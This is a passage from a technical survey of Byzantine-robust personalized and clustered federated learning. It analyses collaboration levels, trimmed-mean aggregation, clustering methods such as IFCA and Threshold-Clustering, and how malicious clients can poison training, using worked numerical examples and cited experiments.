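The choice of κ matters even more. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), and the rule in the simulations, a trimmed mean after nearest neighbor mixing, has been proved only to have a κ of at most 4.6 with 100 attackers. Putting 4.6 into the formula lowers c from 0.59 to 0.13, so a client that relied only on the proven bound would hardly collaborate.

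### How well the formula did in simulation

Allouah and colleagues compared the c given by the formula with the c that gave the lowest average error over 20 runs. The two values followed similar trends as the researchers varied the heterogeneity, the number of attackers and the noise. When honest clients were nearly identical, the best c was close to 1. With 100 attackers, the best c stayed below 1 even when σ was raised to 31. With 150 attackers, it reduced the error by about half compared with local estimation, as in the table.

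This agreement is encouraging, but the test was easy. The attackers used sign flipping, sending the negative of an honest value. The true means were centered on 10, so the false values were near −10, about five standard deviations from the center of the honest local means. An attack that stayed within the honest spread would have been a harder test. The formula was also given the true number of attackers and the true heterogeneity.

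### The general theorem, and when the best c is zero

The main theorem covers binary classification with losses that are smooth and strongly convex. It bounds the client's excess risk, which is its expected loss on new data minus the lowest it could achieve with the same kind of model. After enough training steps, the excess risk is with high probability at most about

5Lc²κG²/μ² + 2cΦ + 4β · √[(1 − c + c/(n − f))²/m + c²/(m(n − f))].

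Here L and μ are upper and lower bounds on the curvature of the loss, and G² bounds the spread of the honest gradients. The mismatch Φ is the largest difference, over all models, between the expected loss on the client's distribution and on the honest group's. The factor β grows with the pseudo-dimension P, a measure of the model class's complexity that for linear models is roughly the number of parameters.

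The attack term grows as c² because each step multiplies the robust rule's error by c, and the excess loss is proportional to the square of that error. The mismatch penalty grows in proportion to c. The sampling term shrinks as c rises, fastest when c is small. The main argument for an intermediate c is that it gives most of the reduction in sampling error while keeping the other two terms much smaller. With 17 honest clients, c = 0.5 gives 61 percent of the reduction that c = 1 would give, with half the mismatch penalty and a quarter of the attack term.

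Dropping constants and logarithms, Allouah and colleagues obtain

c* ≈ (√(P/m) − Φ) / ((f/n)G²),

cut off at 0 and 1. The best c is zero when the mismatch Φ is at least √(P/m). For a model class with P = 10, that threshold is 0.32 with 100 examples and 0.1 with 1,000, so a client with more data should train alone at a smaller mismatch. The number of attackers does not affect the threshold, because for small c the attack error c² is negligible next to the other terms. It affects only how far c should rise once collaboration is worthwhile.

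The exact zero is probably an artifact of the bound. In the mean-estimation formula, c shrinks as the client becomes more unusual but never reaches zero, because the mismatch adds c²D² to the error. The same holds for smooth, strongly convex losses if nobody attacks, because giving the group's objective a small weight c moves the optimum by an amount of order c, which raises the client's loss by only order c². A little collaboration could therefore still help a client beyond the threshold, though not by much.

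The formula is also only a guide to how c should scale. It can't be used to calculate c because it leaves out the factor 5L/μ², which is 500 when L = 1 and μ = 0.1.

### Phishing websites and handwritten digits

The real-data tests used 20 clients to recognize phishing websites with logistic regression and classify MNIST digits with a small neural network. Allouah and colleagues gave clients uneven mixtures of classes, tested each client's model on data with the same mixture, and averaged the results over five runs. The defense was again a trimmed mean after nearest neighbor mixing, and the main attack was sign flipping.

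Full collaboration was not the best choice when there were about six or more attackers, when clients differed a lot, or when each client had plenty of data. With nine attackers, it failed, with accuracy below 50 percent. This is expected because f/(n − 2f) is then 4.5, compared with 0.21 for three attackers. On MNIST with little local data and three or six attackers, an intermediate collaboration level c beat both extremes. On the phishing task, the more data clients had, the fewer attackers it took for local training to outperform robust federated learning.

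An additional phishing experiment used Auto-FOE, an attack that searches for the most damaging multiple of the honest average to send. This is a stronger test than plain sign flipping, but none of the MNIST experiments used it.

These tests show that a good c often exists, but not that a client could find it, because Allouah and colleagues chose the best value after comparing results across values of c.

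The theory also does not cover the neural network, because the network's loss is not convex. The network has roughly 4.3 million parameters, far more than the few thousand images a client could have, so √(P/m) would be well above 1. The mismatch Φ cannot exceed 1 when losses lie between 0 and 1, so a client following the formula with such a network would never train alone. For deep networks, then, only experiments and analogy with simpler models support lowering c as attackers or heterogeneity increase.

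### What a client has to know

A client can estimate the noise σ²/m from its own data. The other quantities in the mean-estimation formula depend on other clients: the number of attackers, the spread Δ² of the honest means and the client's distance D from their average.

Even without an attack, D is hard to estimate. In the default setting, the squared error of a local mean is 11.25 while D² is typically about 4, so a client cannot tell whether it is unusual or just had an unlucky sample. Comparing many parameters at once would average out some of this noise, but clients with little data would still have the least reliable estimates.

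Attackers could also distort the estimate of Δ², and therefore the choice of c. Suppose 100 of the 600 clients are malicious, and the server estimates Δ² by subtracting the sampling noise from the variance of all reported means. If half of the attackers report values 20 units above the center and half report values 20 units below, the estimate rises from 4 to 68 and c falls from 0.59 to 0.11. This largely prevents collaboration without corrupting any model. If they all report the exact center instead, the estimate falls to 1.5 and c rises to 0.71, which leaves clients more exposed to a later attack. A robust measure of spread would limit both distortions but not remove them. Attackers could also behave honestly until the clients have set c, and then attack.

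As with Ditto's λ, a client could instead compare several values of c on its own validation data. One candidate should be c = 0, which requires no communication and is a safe fallback. But every other candidate requires its own federated run, so five of them would raise the number of gradient computations per step for 20 clients from 400 to 2,000.

### Misjudging the number of attackers

The client needs to know the number of attackers both to choose c and to set how much the robust rule discards. Chen and colleagues studied what happens when the rule is set to withstand f̂ attackers and the true number is f. If f̂ is smaller than f, they prove that the error can be unlimited and training can diverge. If f̂ is at least f, no rule can have a κ below f̂/(n − f − f̂), and some rule comes within a constant factor of that limit.

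Their CIFAR-10 experiments show how lopsided the risk is. Four of the 16 clients were malicious, and the server used a trimmed mean set to withstand f̂ attackers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Setting f̂ | Very uneven data | Moderately uneven | Nearly uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| 4 (correct) | 54.6 | 74.2 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 49.8 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.7 | 72.5 | 74.0 |

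Performance fell by 43 to 50 points when f̂ was set one too low. When it was set three too high, performance fell by 11 points on very uneven data and about two otherwise. The attackers only sent random noise centered on zero, so an attacker's value survived the trimming only when all four attackers' values fell on the same side, which happens for about one parameter in eight. That was enough to ruin the model, and attackers who coordinated could have corrupted every parameter.

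These results favor a cautiously high estimate of the number of attackers when a client chooses c. In the 600-client example, planning for 150 attackers when there are 100 raises the lowest possible κ from 0.25 to 0.43 and lowers c from 0.59 to 0.49. The error rises from 4.6 to about 5.5, which is still less than half the error of local estimation.

### Cheaper and self-tuning alternatives

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) reduces communication in a problem related to that of the 2024 work by having each client fetch models from a small random set of peers in every round. With n clients, the number of messages per round grows as n log n rather than n². Each client must sample enough peers that, with high probability, attackers never dominate its sample during training.

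The saving appears only in large federations. With a sixth of clients malicious, 1,000 rounds and a 95 percent guarantee, the sufficient condition requires about 318 peers out of 600 clients, but only about 410 out of 100,000. The proof covers non-convex losses but still requires an upper limit on the number of attackers. It also assumes a single common objective, so the saving does not yet extend to personal models.

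*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that doesn't need c. All clients share the layers that turn an input into features, and each fits its own final layer, so one federated run serves everyone. Differences between clients add no lasting term to the error bound, provided that one set of features suits every honest client, training starts close to that set, and κ is small.

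On CIFAR-10, with 50 honest and five malicious clients per round, this raised accuracy by 38 to 42 points over a robust shared model. But each client held only two of the ten classes, which made its own task much easier than the shared one, and the comparison did not include local training as a baseline.

Other researchers keep a penalty like Ditto's but choose its strength automatically. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, penalize the distance between a personal model and a shared center rather than the squared distance. As in Fed+, this limits the pull: in mean estimation, each client's estimate stays within λ of its own local mean. They set λ from the noise, the sample size and the number of clients, without knowing the share ε of outliers or the largest distance δ of the other clients from a common center. For observations with variance 1, a good client's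 squared error is then, up to constants and logarithms, at most

1/(nm) + min(δ², 1/m) + ε²/m.

This never exceeds the order of the local error 1/m, and it holds even if the outliers' data is arbitrarily corrupted.

The large constants in their theorem are a problem in practice. In the 600-client example, λ is at least 82, while the standard error of a local mean is 3.4. I calculate from their estimator that 100 colluding attackers could then move every honest client's estimate by about 16.

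A client would therefore want a much smaller λ. Duan and Wang leave a single multiplier to be tuned, which all clients share. Setting λ near 3.4 would limit the shift to about one standard error.

Their guarantee also weakens in regression when a client's data hardly varies in some direction. *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (Kim, 2026) addresses this by penalizing differences between the two models' predictions rather than their parameters. Kim proves that the resulting error is never worse than with independent learning, up to logarithmic factors, even when the tasks are unrelated. This is close to the guarantee a client would want from an automatic choice of c. But Kim's method, like Duan and Wang's, solves one central optimization problem over everyone's data, whereas a malicious client in federated learning can change its messages from round to round.

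*Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) uses the clients' gradients to adjust collaboration during training, but mentions robustness to adversarial clients only as a broader benefit.

Better tuning cannot eliminate the attackers' influence. In *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, Managoli, Prabhakaran and Diggavi (2025) study clients whose data comes from a mixture of normal distributions. Their algorithm's error grows almost linearly with the ratio of corrupted to uncorrupted samples, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

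## One model per group: clustered federated learning

Ditto and the collaboration level c both tie each client to something that all clients share, even when some clients have little in common. Clustered federated learning instead assumes that honest clients fall into a few clusters whose members have the same or nearly the same task, and trains one model per cluster.

In the seven-client example, the server then no longer has to determine whether the two clients that sent 10 are attackers. One group gets a model at 0 and the other a model at 10, so every honest client gets the model it needs either way.

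Robust aggregation can work again within groups of similar clients, unless attackers gather in a small group and dominate it. The benefit of clustering therefore depends on how the groups form and who can join them.

### Splitting a model that has stopped improving

Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019), in *Clustered Federated Learning*, start from cases where no single model can suit everyone. If half the clients find people with glasses attractive and the other half do not, a shared model that rates photographs of faces must be wrong for one half. Their method does not require the number of clusters in advance:

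1. All clients train one model by federated averaging until the average update is close to zero.
2. The server checks the individual updates. If they are all short, the model suits everyone and the procedure stops.
3. If some are still long, the server computes the cosine similarity of every pair of updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It then splits the clients into two groups so that the highest similarity between members of different groups is as low as possible.
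4. Each group trains its own model in the same way and may split again.

The split works because the clients' gradients must sum to zero once training has converged. Suppose the best parameter value is 0 for three clients and 10 for two others, and their shared model has settled at 4. With the loss ½(θ − x)², where θ is the shared parameter and x is a client's best value, the gradient is 4 for each of the first three clients and −6 for each of the other two, so the five gradients add up to zero. Clients with the same task have gradients that point in the same direction, and the two groups' gradients point in opposite directions.

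Clients' gradients are noisy because each client has limited data. Let γ be the size of the noise in a client's gradient divided by the length of the true gradient. If there are two clusters and γ is the same for all clients, Sattler and colleagues' separation theorem guarantees a similarity of at least 1 − 2γ² within a cluster and at most −(1 − 2γ²) across clusters. The split is then correct whenever γ is below about 0.71. For k clusters, the theorem implies a limit of sin(π/(4(k − 1))), which is only about 0.09 for ten clusters. These limits are for the worst case, and in simulations with random gradients in 100 dimensions, the split was almost always correct even with more than ten clusters and γ above 1.

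If splitting clients into groups makes the models worse, the server can go back to the shared model, so in principle clustering never reduces accuracy. Under attack, this safeguard depends on honest accuracy reports, unless each client uses its own data to decide which model to use.

Sattler and colleagues treat attackers as clients that do not fit with the rest, so repeated splitting should eventually put them in their own cluster. This is plausible for attackers who run the proper software on altered data, since their data is just another distribution. But the separation theorem does not cover clients that send arbitrary updates, and such a client can imitate any cluster.

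*On the Byzantine Robustness of Clustered Federated Learning*, which the same three researchers published with Thomas Wiegand in 2020, applies the method to attackers. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, describe the resulting rule as splitting the clients into two groups by cosine similarity, averaging the updates in the larger group and dropping the rest. The rule therefore relies on the larger group being honest. An honest minority has no influence on the model and, unlike in the 2019 method, gets no model of its own. If 60 clients need one model and 40 need another, a perfect split still discards the 40 clients' updates, even when nobody attacks.

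Li, Ngai and Voigt tested this rule with 20 clients, five of them malicious, on a very uneven split of CIFAR-10. Without an attack it reached 61.5 percent accuracy, slightly below the 63.4 percent of plain averaging. When the attackers sent a hugely scaled-up reversal of the honest average, accuracy fell to 10 percent, no better than guessing. The same happened on evenly split data. Cosine similarity ignores length, so one round in which the attackers land in the larger group is probably enough to ruin the model. Clipping the updates before applying the rule raised accuracy to 78.4 percent on even data but only to 31.2 percent on uneven data.

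*EBS-CFL* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) also filters gradients by direction. This clustered scheme hides individual gradients from the server, discards negatively correlated ones and takes a weighted combination of the positively correlated ones. The filter should stop attackers who reverse the honest direction, but it is less useful against those who stay close to it.

### Clustering models that clients trained alone

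Ghosh, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment*, designed a clustered method for attackers who may send anything. It has three stages:

1. Each client trains a model on its own data and sends it to the server.
2. The server clusters these models by distance. It can use a robust version of K-means, which repeatedly assigns each model to the nearest cluster center and then recomputes the centers. To find a new center, the server takes the geometric median of the assigned models and averages only those within a set distance of it.
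3. Each cluster trains a joint model with a robust aggregation rule such as the trimmed mean.

The third stage has to be robust because the second cannot keep attackers out of the groups. An attacker can send a model that looks like an honest client's, then misbehave after the server has fixed the groups.

Suppose each client has n examples, the model has d parameters, a cluster has M honest members and there are A attackers in total. For strongly convex losses and well-separated clusters, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the error in the cluster's parameters is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

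(A/(M + A)) · d/√n + d/√(nM).

The first term is the damage attackers can do, and its fraction includes all A attackers, as if they all belonged to this one cluster. The second term is the sampling error, which falls as the cluster grows. The fraction must be below one half for every cluster, so the total number of attackers must be smaller than the number of honest clients in the smallest cluster. When clustering is imperfect, wrongly grouped honest clients also count as attackers in the theorem, since their gradients lead toward a different model.

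This approach is limited by its need for local models good enough to reveal the clusters. If each client has plenty of data, the server can link models that lie close together. The K-means version works with less data, provided the clusters are far enough apart and the starting assignment is reasonable. The clients with the least data most need help from others, but they are also the hardest to assign to a cluster. Neural networks are also difficult to cluster this way, because two networks trained separately on similar data can end up with very different parameters.

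Ghosh and colleagues report that, in typical settings, their method's error is at least 53 percent lower than that of non-robust methods on synthetic data and at least 33 percent lower on search-ranking data from Yahoo.

### Letting each client choose its model

Ghosh, Yin and Ramchandran, three of the four researchers behind the three-stage method, took a different approach with Jichan Chung in 2020. Their Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA) forms the groups and trains the models at the same time. In each round:

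1. The server sends all k group models to every client.
2. Each client computes the loss of each model on its own data and chooses the one with the lowest loss.
3. It returns the number of that model along with its gradient. In a variant, it trains the model for several steps and returns the result.
4. The server averages what it receives for each group and updates the k models.

Downloads are k times as large as in ordinary federated learning, but clients do not need good local models at the start and can correct a wrong choice of group in a later round. They also choose using data that no attacker can tamper with. A client whose group model has become useless can switch to another group.

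With plain averaging, however, a single attacker can corrupt any group's model. *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (Tao, Yang and Kulkarni, 2023) therefore replaces the average in step 4 with the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean. In its setting, an attacker may name any group in any round and send any gradient. The attacker does not have to resemble the group it joins, because the server accepts each client's claim about which group it belongs to.

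### What the guarantee assumes

Let α be the malicious share of all clients and p the share that belongs to the smallest honest cluster. The trimmed mean discards a fraction β of the values at each end. Tao and colleagues prove that the error in every cluster's parameters shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches at most the order of

(d/ε) · (β/√n + 1/√(pmn)),

where m is the number of clients, n is now the smallest number of examples any honest client has, and ε is a margin by which β stays below one half. The main condition on the attackers is approximately

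4α/p ≤ β < 1/2.

The theorem also assumes that the server knows the number of clusters. If the server trains too few models, clients with different tasks have to share one, while training too many may split a cluster into smaller groups that attackers can dominate more easily.

Each cluster's expected loss must be strongly convex, which excludes ordinary neural networks. Each model must also start within ¼√(λ/L) · Δ of its cluster's best parameters, where Δ is the smallest distance between two clusters' best parameters, and λ and L are lower and upper bounds on the curvature of the loss. When L is 100 times λ, that is only a fortieth of Δ. Tao and colleagues call this starting requirement a limitation and suggest that clients could first send some information to help the server initialize the models.

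The clusters also have to be far enough apart for clients to identify their own. Under these conditions, the expected loss of a wrong model exceeds that of the right one by at least λΔ²/4. A client can only estimate each loss from n examples with variance η². By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that it picks a particular wrong model over the right one is at most on the order of η²/(λ²Δ⁴n). Halving the distance between clusters therefore requires 16 times as many examples per client to keep the same bound.

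The proof also uses a fresh part of each client's data in every round, so that earlier rounds cannot bias the choice of model. Tao and colleagues split the data into 2T parts for T rounds. Their own simulations run for 300 rounds, which would take 600 parts, so a client with 100 examples could not do this.

### The smallest cluster sets the limit

Because β must be below one half, the condition 4α/p ≤ β means α must be less than p/8. With 400 clients and the honest ones split equally among ten clusters, p is just under 0.1 and α must be below about 1.2 percent, so the guarantee covers at most four attackers. The guarantee must hold even if they all join the same cluster.

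The 4 comes from the proof, where Tao and colleagues show only that at least a quarter of a cluster's honest members choose its model in a given round, and compare the total number of attackers with that quarter. If every honest client chose correctly, the attackers would have to equal the whole cluster in number to make up half of its group. The three-stage method has this limit and would allow up to 35 attackers here if its other conditions held.

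The table shows what happens if all the attackers join the smallest cluster and every honest client is in its correct cluster. The last two columns give f/(n − 2f), the lowest κ that any aggregation rule can have.

| Attackers among 400 clients | Honest clients in smallest cluster | Attackers' share of that group | Lowest κ in that group | Lowest κ with one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39 | 9% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
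| 20 | 38 | 34% | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 37 | 45% | 4.3 | 0.09 |
| 36 | 36 | 50% | no finite value | 0.11 |

Four attackers in one cluster are about as hard to withstand as 36 in a federation with a single model. With 36 attackers in one cluster, the median fails. If all the malicious values are higher than the honest ones, the median of the 72 values is halfway between the highest honest value and the lowest malicious one, so the attackers can make the median as large as they like by raising their values. With one more attacker, the median would be a malicious value.

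Clustering still has two advantages in this example. The other nine clusters contain no attackers, so the damage is confined to a tenth of the honest clients, whereas a corrupted global model would affect all of them. Clustering can also reduce the lasting error κG², even in the cluster with 20 attackers, if it cuts G² more than 20-fold, which is possible when clients within a cluster differ only by sampling noise. But under IFCA, honest clients in a corrupted cluster may move to a neighboring one, making it less uniform, and the attackers can follow them.

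Even when the guarantee applies, the error bound is not very useful. With four attackers, β must be about 0.41, so ε can be no larger than 0.09. The attack term is then more than four times d/√n, while a client training alone would typically have an error on the order of √(d/n). The true error may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem does not show that joining the group is worthwhile in this case.

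The version for the median requires larger clusters. If its remaining constants equal 1, the smallest cluster must have more than 16·d·log N honest clients, where d is the number of parameters and N is the total number of examples. With 40,000 examples, that is about 170 clients for one parameter and about 3,400 for 20. The median version does not cover the 400-client example, even without attackers.

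Tao and colleagues' simulations fall outside their guarantee. They used linear regression with two, five, ten or fifteen equal clusters and 40 clients per cluster. Five percent of clients were malicious, and the trimmed mean removed 5 percent of values at each end (β = 0.05). The value of 4α/p was 0.42 with two clusters and above 1 with five or more. Heavier trimming could have met the condition with two clusters, but no amount of trimming could have met it with five or more.

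The attack was also mild. The malicious clients sent outlying gradients, but they chose their clusters by lowest loss, as honest clients do, and did not concentrate on one. In the setting with 400 clients, all 20 attackers could have joined a cluster with 38 honest members and made up 34 percent of it, while the trimming rule dropped only 5 percent at each end.

Under these conditions, robust IFCA generally had lower error than plain IFCA. The three-stage method was the most accurate with 20 or 50 parameters but the least accurate in high dimensions, where its clustering worked less well and it could not correct mistakes later. All the methods got worse as the number of clusters rose. The results suggest that robust IFCA can cope with scattered attackers well beyond what the theorem covers, but the experiments did not include the concentrated attack that sets the theorem's limit.

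In the framework of Liu, Shan and colleagues, the server keeps a list of models, at least one of which is guaranteed to perform well. The framework does not require an honest majority or place a strict limit on the share of honest clients. Someone still has to choose a model from the list, and a client could do so with its own data, much as in IFCA. But if clusters need different models, one good model on the list would not be enough for everyone.

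### Wrong clusters without any attacker

*Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023) gives small examples in which clustering goes wrong even though every client is honest. In its example for IFCA, two clients have losses (x + 0.5)² and (x − 0.5)², so one needs a model at −0.5 and the other at 0.5. The server starts its two models at −1.5 and 0.

Both clients choose the model at 0, where each has a loss of 0.25. The other model, at −1.5, would give them losses of 1 and 4. At 0 their gradients are 1 and −1, which average to zero, so the model never moves. Neither client chooses the other model, so it does not move either. The variant in which clients train for several steps also gets stuck, because their trained models lie equally far on either side of 0 and average back to it.

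The same thing happens if the second model starts anywhere between −1.5 and 0.5, not only at 0. Both clients choose it and, with small enough steps, their average gradient brings it to 0. The example is consistent with Tao and colleagues' theorem, which would require each model to start within 0.25 of its target, but it shows that this requirement matters in practice. Robust aggregation would not help, since there is nothing to filter out.

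Recursive splitting can fail because of noise. In Werner and colleagues' example, client 1 has the gradient x and client 2 has x − ½. Client 3 has the same task as client 2, but its noisy gradient is x or x − 1 with equal probability. The shared model settles where the expected gradients sum to zero, at x = 1/3. Client 1's gradient is positive there and client 2's is negative, while client 3's is positive half the time. In those cases the server groups client 3 with client 1, and later splits cannot reunite it with client 2. (Werner and colleagues put the shared model at 1/4 and describe the wrong groups differently, but they reach the same conclusion, that clients 2 and 3 can end up apart.)

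Here the noise in client 3's gradient is three times the true gradient, far above the separation theorem's limit. Averaging the updates over several rounds before splitting would make the mistake less likely. This mistake is also less harmful than IFCA's. Splitting too finely deprives a client of some useful data and, at worst, leaves it training alone, while IFCA's error makes clients with different needs share a model.

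In a third example, which uses a simpler method, each client has its own model and the server regroups the clients by their current gradients in every round. Two clients share an optimum at 0, and the third client's optimum is at 2. The first round groups them correctly, but one of the pair then reaches a point at 1 where its gradient is zero, just as the third client reaches its optimum. The server groups these two together because both gradients are zero, and the client at 1 stays there. More generally, all gradients approach zero as models converge, so even clients with quite different tasks end up with similar gradients. Werner and colleagues use these failures to motivate their own algorithm, in which each client compares gradients computed at its own model in every step.

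### Attacks on the grouping itself

Attackers can presumably cause the same grouping failures that occur by accident. Vo, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning*, tested this with two attacks that make the server group together clients whose data differ and then worsen the mismatch. The attackers needed no knowledge of the honest clients or the defenses.

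The attacks targeted two clustered schemes, FL+HC and PACFL. FL+HC groups clients by the similarity of their updates to a shared model. The attacks harmed up to 54 percent of clients, with accuracy losses of up to 48 percent. When only 0.1 percent of clients were malicious, the attacks still harmed about 4 percent, or roughly 40 victims per attacker. Adding either of two existing defenses, FLTrust and FLAME, did not stop the attacks. Under FL+HC, they still harmed up to 38 percent of clients, whose accuracy fell by 18 to 38 percent.

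These results weaken the argument that clustering contains the damage. In the 400-client example, attackers could damage only the cluster they joined because every honest client was already in the right cluster. When attackers can also influence where honest clients are placed, the harm spreads to clusters the attackers may never have joined. The figures do not carry over directly to IFCA, where honest clients choose their own clusters. But IFCA's clients choose among models that attackers help to train, and Tao and colleagues rule out serious misplacement only when the models start close to their targets and there are few attackers.

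### Groups of unlike clients that vote

*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite and groups clients with different data together. It trains one model per group, and the models vote on each prediction. A malicious client belongs to only one group, so it can control at most one vote.

The server has every client train the same starting model for one pass over its data. It clusters the updates to estimate which clients have the same type of data, then builds each group by taking one client from each cluster. Each group trains its own model, and the final prediction is the class that gets the most votes from these models.

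This design allows a guarantee for individual predictions. An attacker who takes over a group that voted correctly can move its vote from the right class to a rival, which reduces the lead by two. A prediction is therefore safe from m attackers if the right class leads by more than 2m votes, or by exactly 2m if it wins ties. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples for which this holds. If there are 20 groups and all vote correctly, the prediction can withstand any nine attackers.

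Nakada and colleagues ran their test on MNIST with 100 clients of five types. Clients of each type held two of the ten digits, and each client had 50 training examples. They compared their method with random grouping and with grouping clients by their true type.

| Grouping | Accuracy with no attackers | Most attackers with certified accuracy above 80% | Most attackers with certified accuracy above 60% |
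|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike clients (CARVY-FL) | 90.2% | 5 | 9 |
| Random | 89.7% | 2 | 3 |
| Like with like | 26.7% | none | none |

Like-with-like clustering does badly because each model was trained on only two digits but votes on all ten. This is not a fair test of clustered learning as personalization, where each client would use only its own group's model on its own two digits. Voting gives every client the same answer, which suits clients that hold different parts of one task but cannot help those that want different answers to the same input, such as the ones who disagree about glasses.

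On Fashion MNIST, CARVY-FL also withstood up to about twice as many attackers as random grouping at similar certified accuracy. The results varied more, partly because the server misjudged the types in one of ten trials with 50 examples per client and one of ten with 500.

Nakada and colleagues also ran actual backdoor attacks, with 500 examples per client. One to three attackers were enough to raise the attack success rate on a single global model to nearly 100 percent. With eight attackers, CARVY-FL's rate was about 50 percent lower than that of random grouping on MNIST and about 40 percent lower on Fashion MNIST. With ten or eleven attackers, CARVY-FL's rate was sometimes higher than that of random grouping. The researchers placed each attacker in a different CARVY-FL group, so ten attackers reached 10 of the 20 groups, compared with an average of 8.7 under random grouping.

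Attackers can also influence which group they join by falsifying their first update, which the server uses to infer their type. Like-with-like clustering has the same weakness. Random grouping avoids it by assigning clients according to their ID numbers, which don't depend on their updates.

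## A separate set of peers for each client

Clustered methods use a single division of the clients into groups, which harms any client placed in the wrong group. Some researchers instead let each client combine only updates similar to its own. The client ignores dissimilar updates, whether they come from attackers or from honest clients with a different task, so an attacker can only do harm with updates similar enough for the client to accept.

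### Comparing gradients at the client's own model

Werner and colleagues propose Federated-Clustering as a remedy for the failures they found in IFCA and recursive splitting. As in Allouah and colleagues' algorithm, each client collects the others' gradients at its own model. But instead of estimating the average gradient of all honest clients, it looks only for gradients near its own. It uses a subroutine called Threshold-Clustering:

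1. The client takes its own gradient as its first estimate, v.
2. It keeps every gradient within a radius τ of v and replaces each of the others with v.
3. It averages all the resulting values to get a new v, and repeats step 2 several times.
4. It moves its model against the final v.

The client replaces distant gradients with v instead of dropping them. If few gradients lie nearby, most of the values in the average therefore equal v, and the estimate hardly moves.

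Suppose there are seven clients and each gradient is a single number. The client's own gradient is 11, its one true peer sends 9, and the expected gradient for their task is 10. The other five clients send 0, and the radius is 3. The first step gives (11 + 9 + 5 · 11)/7, or about 10.7, the second gives 10.5, and the estimate approaches 10. If one of the other five is an attacker and sends 20 instead, the estimates stay the same. If it sends 14, exactly 3 away from the client's own gradient, the estimate settles at 11.3, which is farther from 10 than the 11 the client started with.

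The client starts afresh in every round, so it can recover from an early mistake. But communication grows as N², where N is the number of clients, as it does in Allouah and colleagues' algorithm. In their MNIST experiments with 300 clients, Werner and colleagues saved computation by randomly dividing the clients into 16 subgroups in each iteration. This reduced the number of gradients from 90,000 to about 5,600, but left each client with about four peers from its own cluster instead of 74.

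### A cheaper version that needs stronger assumptions

Momentum-Clustering reduces messages per round to the order of N. Each client sends the server its momentum, a running average of the gradients at its own model. The server runs Threshold-Clustering on these vectors, starting from the previous round's cluster centers, and sends each client the center of its cluster. Momentum is less noisy than a single gradient and changes slowly, so a clustering mistake in one round does less damage in the next.

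The theory for this version makes stronger assumptions about the clients. Federated-Clustering allows members of a cluster to hold different data, as long as their gradients are zero at the same models and do not differ too much elsewhere. Momentum-Clustering requires the momentums of a cluster's members to be independent draws from the same distribution in every round.

It also requires the expected momentums of different clusters to stay a minimum distance apart throughout training. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem's conclusion that every client's gradient shrinks toward zero, because every client's momentum then shrinks toward zero too. The guarantee can therefore only apply while some models are still far from their optima. Federated-Clustering does not have this problem, because clients from other clusters still have large gradients at a model that is optimal for one client.

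### Three sources of error

For Threshold-Clustering itself, Werner and colleagues assume that honest gradients within a cluster are independent draws from one distribution with variance at most σ². The expected gradients of different clusters are at least Δ apart, so Δ here measures separation in gradients. Let n be the number of honest clients in the client's cluster, p their share of all clients, and β the malicious share of all clients. If Δ is at least of the order of σ/p, β is at most of the order of p, and the radius is about √(pσΔ), the expected squared error of the estimate is at most of the order of

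σ²/n + σ³/Δ + βσΔ.

The first term is the error that would remain if the client knew who its peers were and averaged their gradients. The second is the error added by having to find those peers, which is smaller when the clusters are farther apart. The third is the error that attackers can add.

The same sum appears in the theorem for Federated-Clustering, which also covers non-convex losses. If cluster members' gradients are similar enough, the average squared gradient of the client's loss over T rounds is at most on the order of the square root of the sum divided by T. A client that trains alone would have σ² in place of the sum. By this bound, attackers slow training but do not leave a permanent error like the κG² of a shared model.

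This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the theorem concerns the loss on the client's own training data, which the client could minimize alone given enough computation. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* notes that, for a similar algorithm, collaborating would be pointless if every client could compute its full gradient at each step. The bound does not measure how much other clients' data improves predictions on new examples, which is usually the reason for collaborating.

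### Why wider separation seems to help attackers

With σ = 1, Δ = 20, n = 50 and β = 0.05, the three terms are 0.02, 0.05 and 1, ignoring constants. The attack term alone equals the variance of the client's own gradient, so the bound does not guarantee any benefit from collaborating, even though only one client in 20 is malicious.

The attack term is proportional to Δ, even though clusters that lie far apart should be easier to tell apart, because a larger Δ lets the client use a larger radius. The client benefits from a larger radius because the theorem limits only the variance of honest gradients, so some of them may lie far from the center. By Chebyshev's inequality, up to σ²/τ² of a client's true peers can lie more than τ from their common mean. With 200 clients, p is 0.25 and the radius is about 2.2, which could exclude up to 20 percent of those peers. If Δ were 80, the client could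 use a radius of 4.5 without much risk of including clients from other clusters, and would exclude at most 5 percent. But an attacker could then send a gradient twice as far from the estimate, which quadruples the squared error it can cause.

The bound is an upper limit with unspecified constants, so it doesn't prove that collaboration fails. A direct calculation for this example gives a much smaller error. Suppose all the true peers fall within the radius and all the other clusters fall outside it. In each step, the peers move the estimate toward their average by p times its distance from that average, while the attackers move it by at most βτ, since the client ignores anything farther away than τ. The two effects balance at a distance of at most (β/p)τ, which here is 0.2 · 2.24, or about 0.45. The attackers therefore add a squared error of at most 0.2, a fifth of the variance of the client's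 own gradient.

The client could also choose a smaller radius. The theorem requires the clusters to be at least Δ apart, so clusters 20 apart also satisfy it with Δ = 4.5. The radius is then a little under half as wide, the three terms are about 0.02, 0.22 and 0.22, and their sum falls from 1.07 to 0.47. Much of the sum's growth with separation therefore comes from the recommended radius rather than the problem itself.

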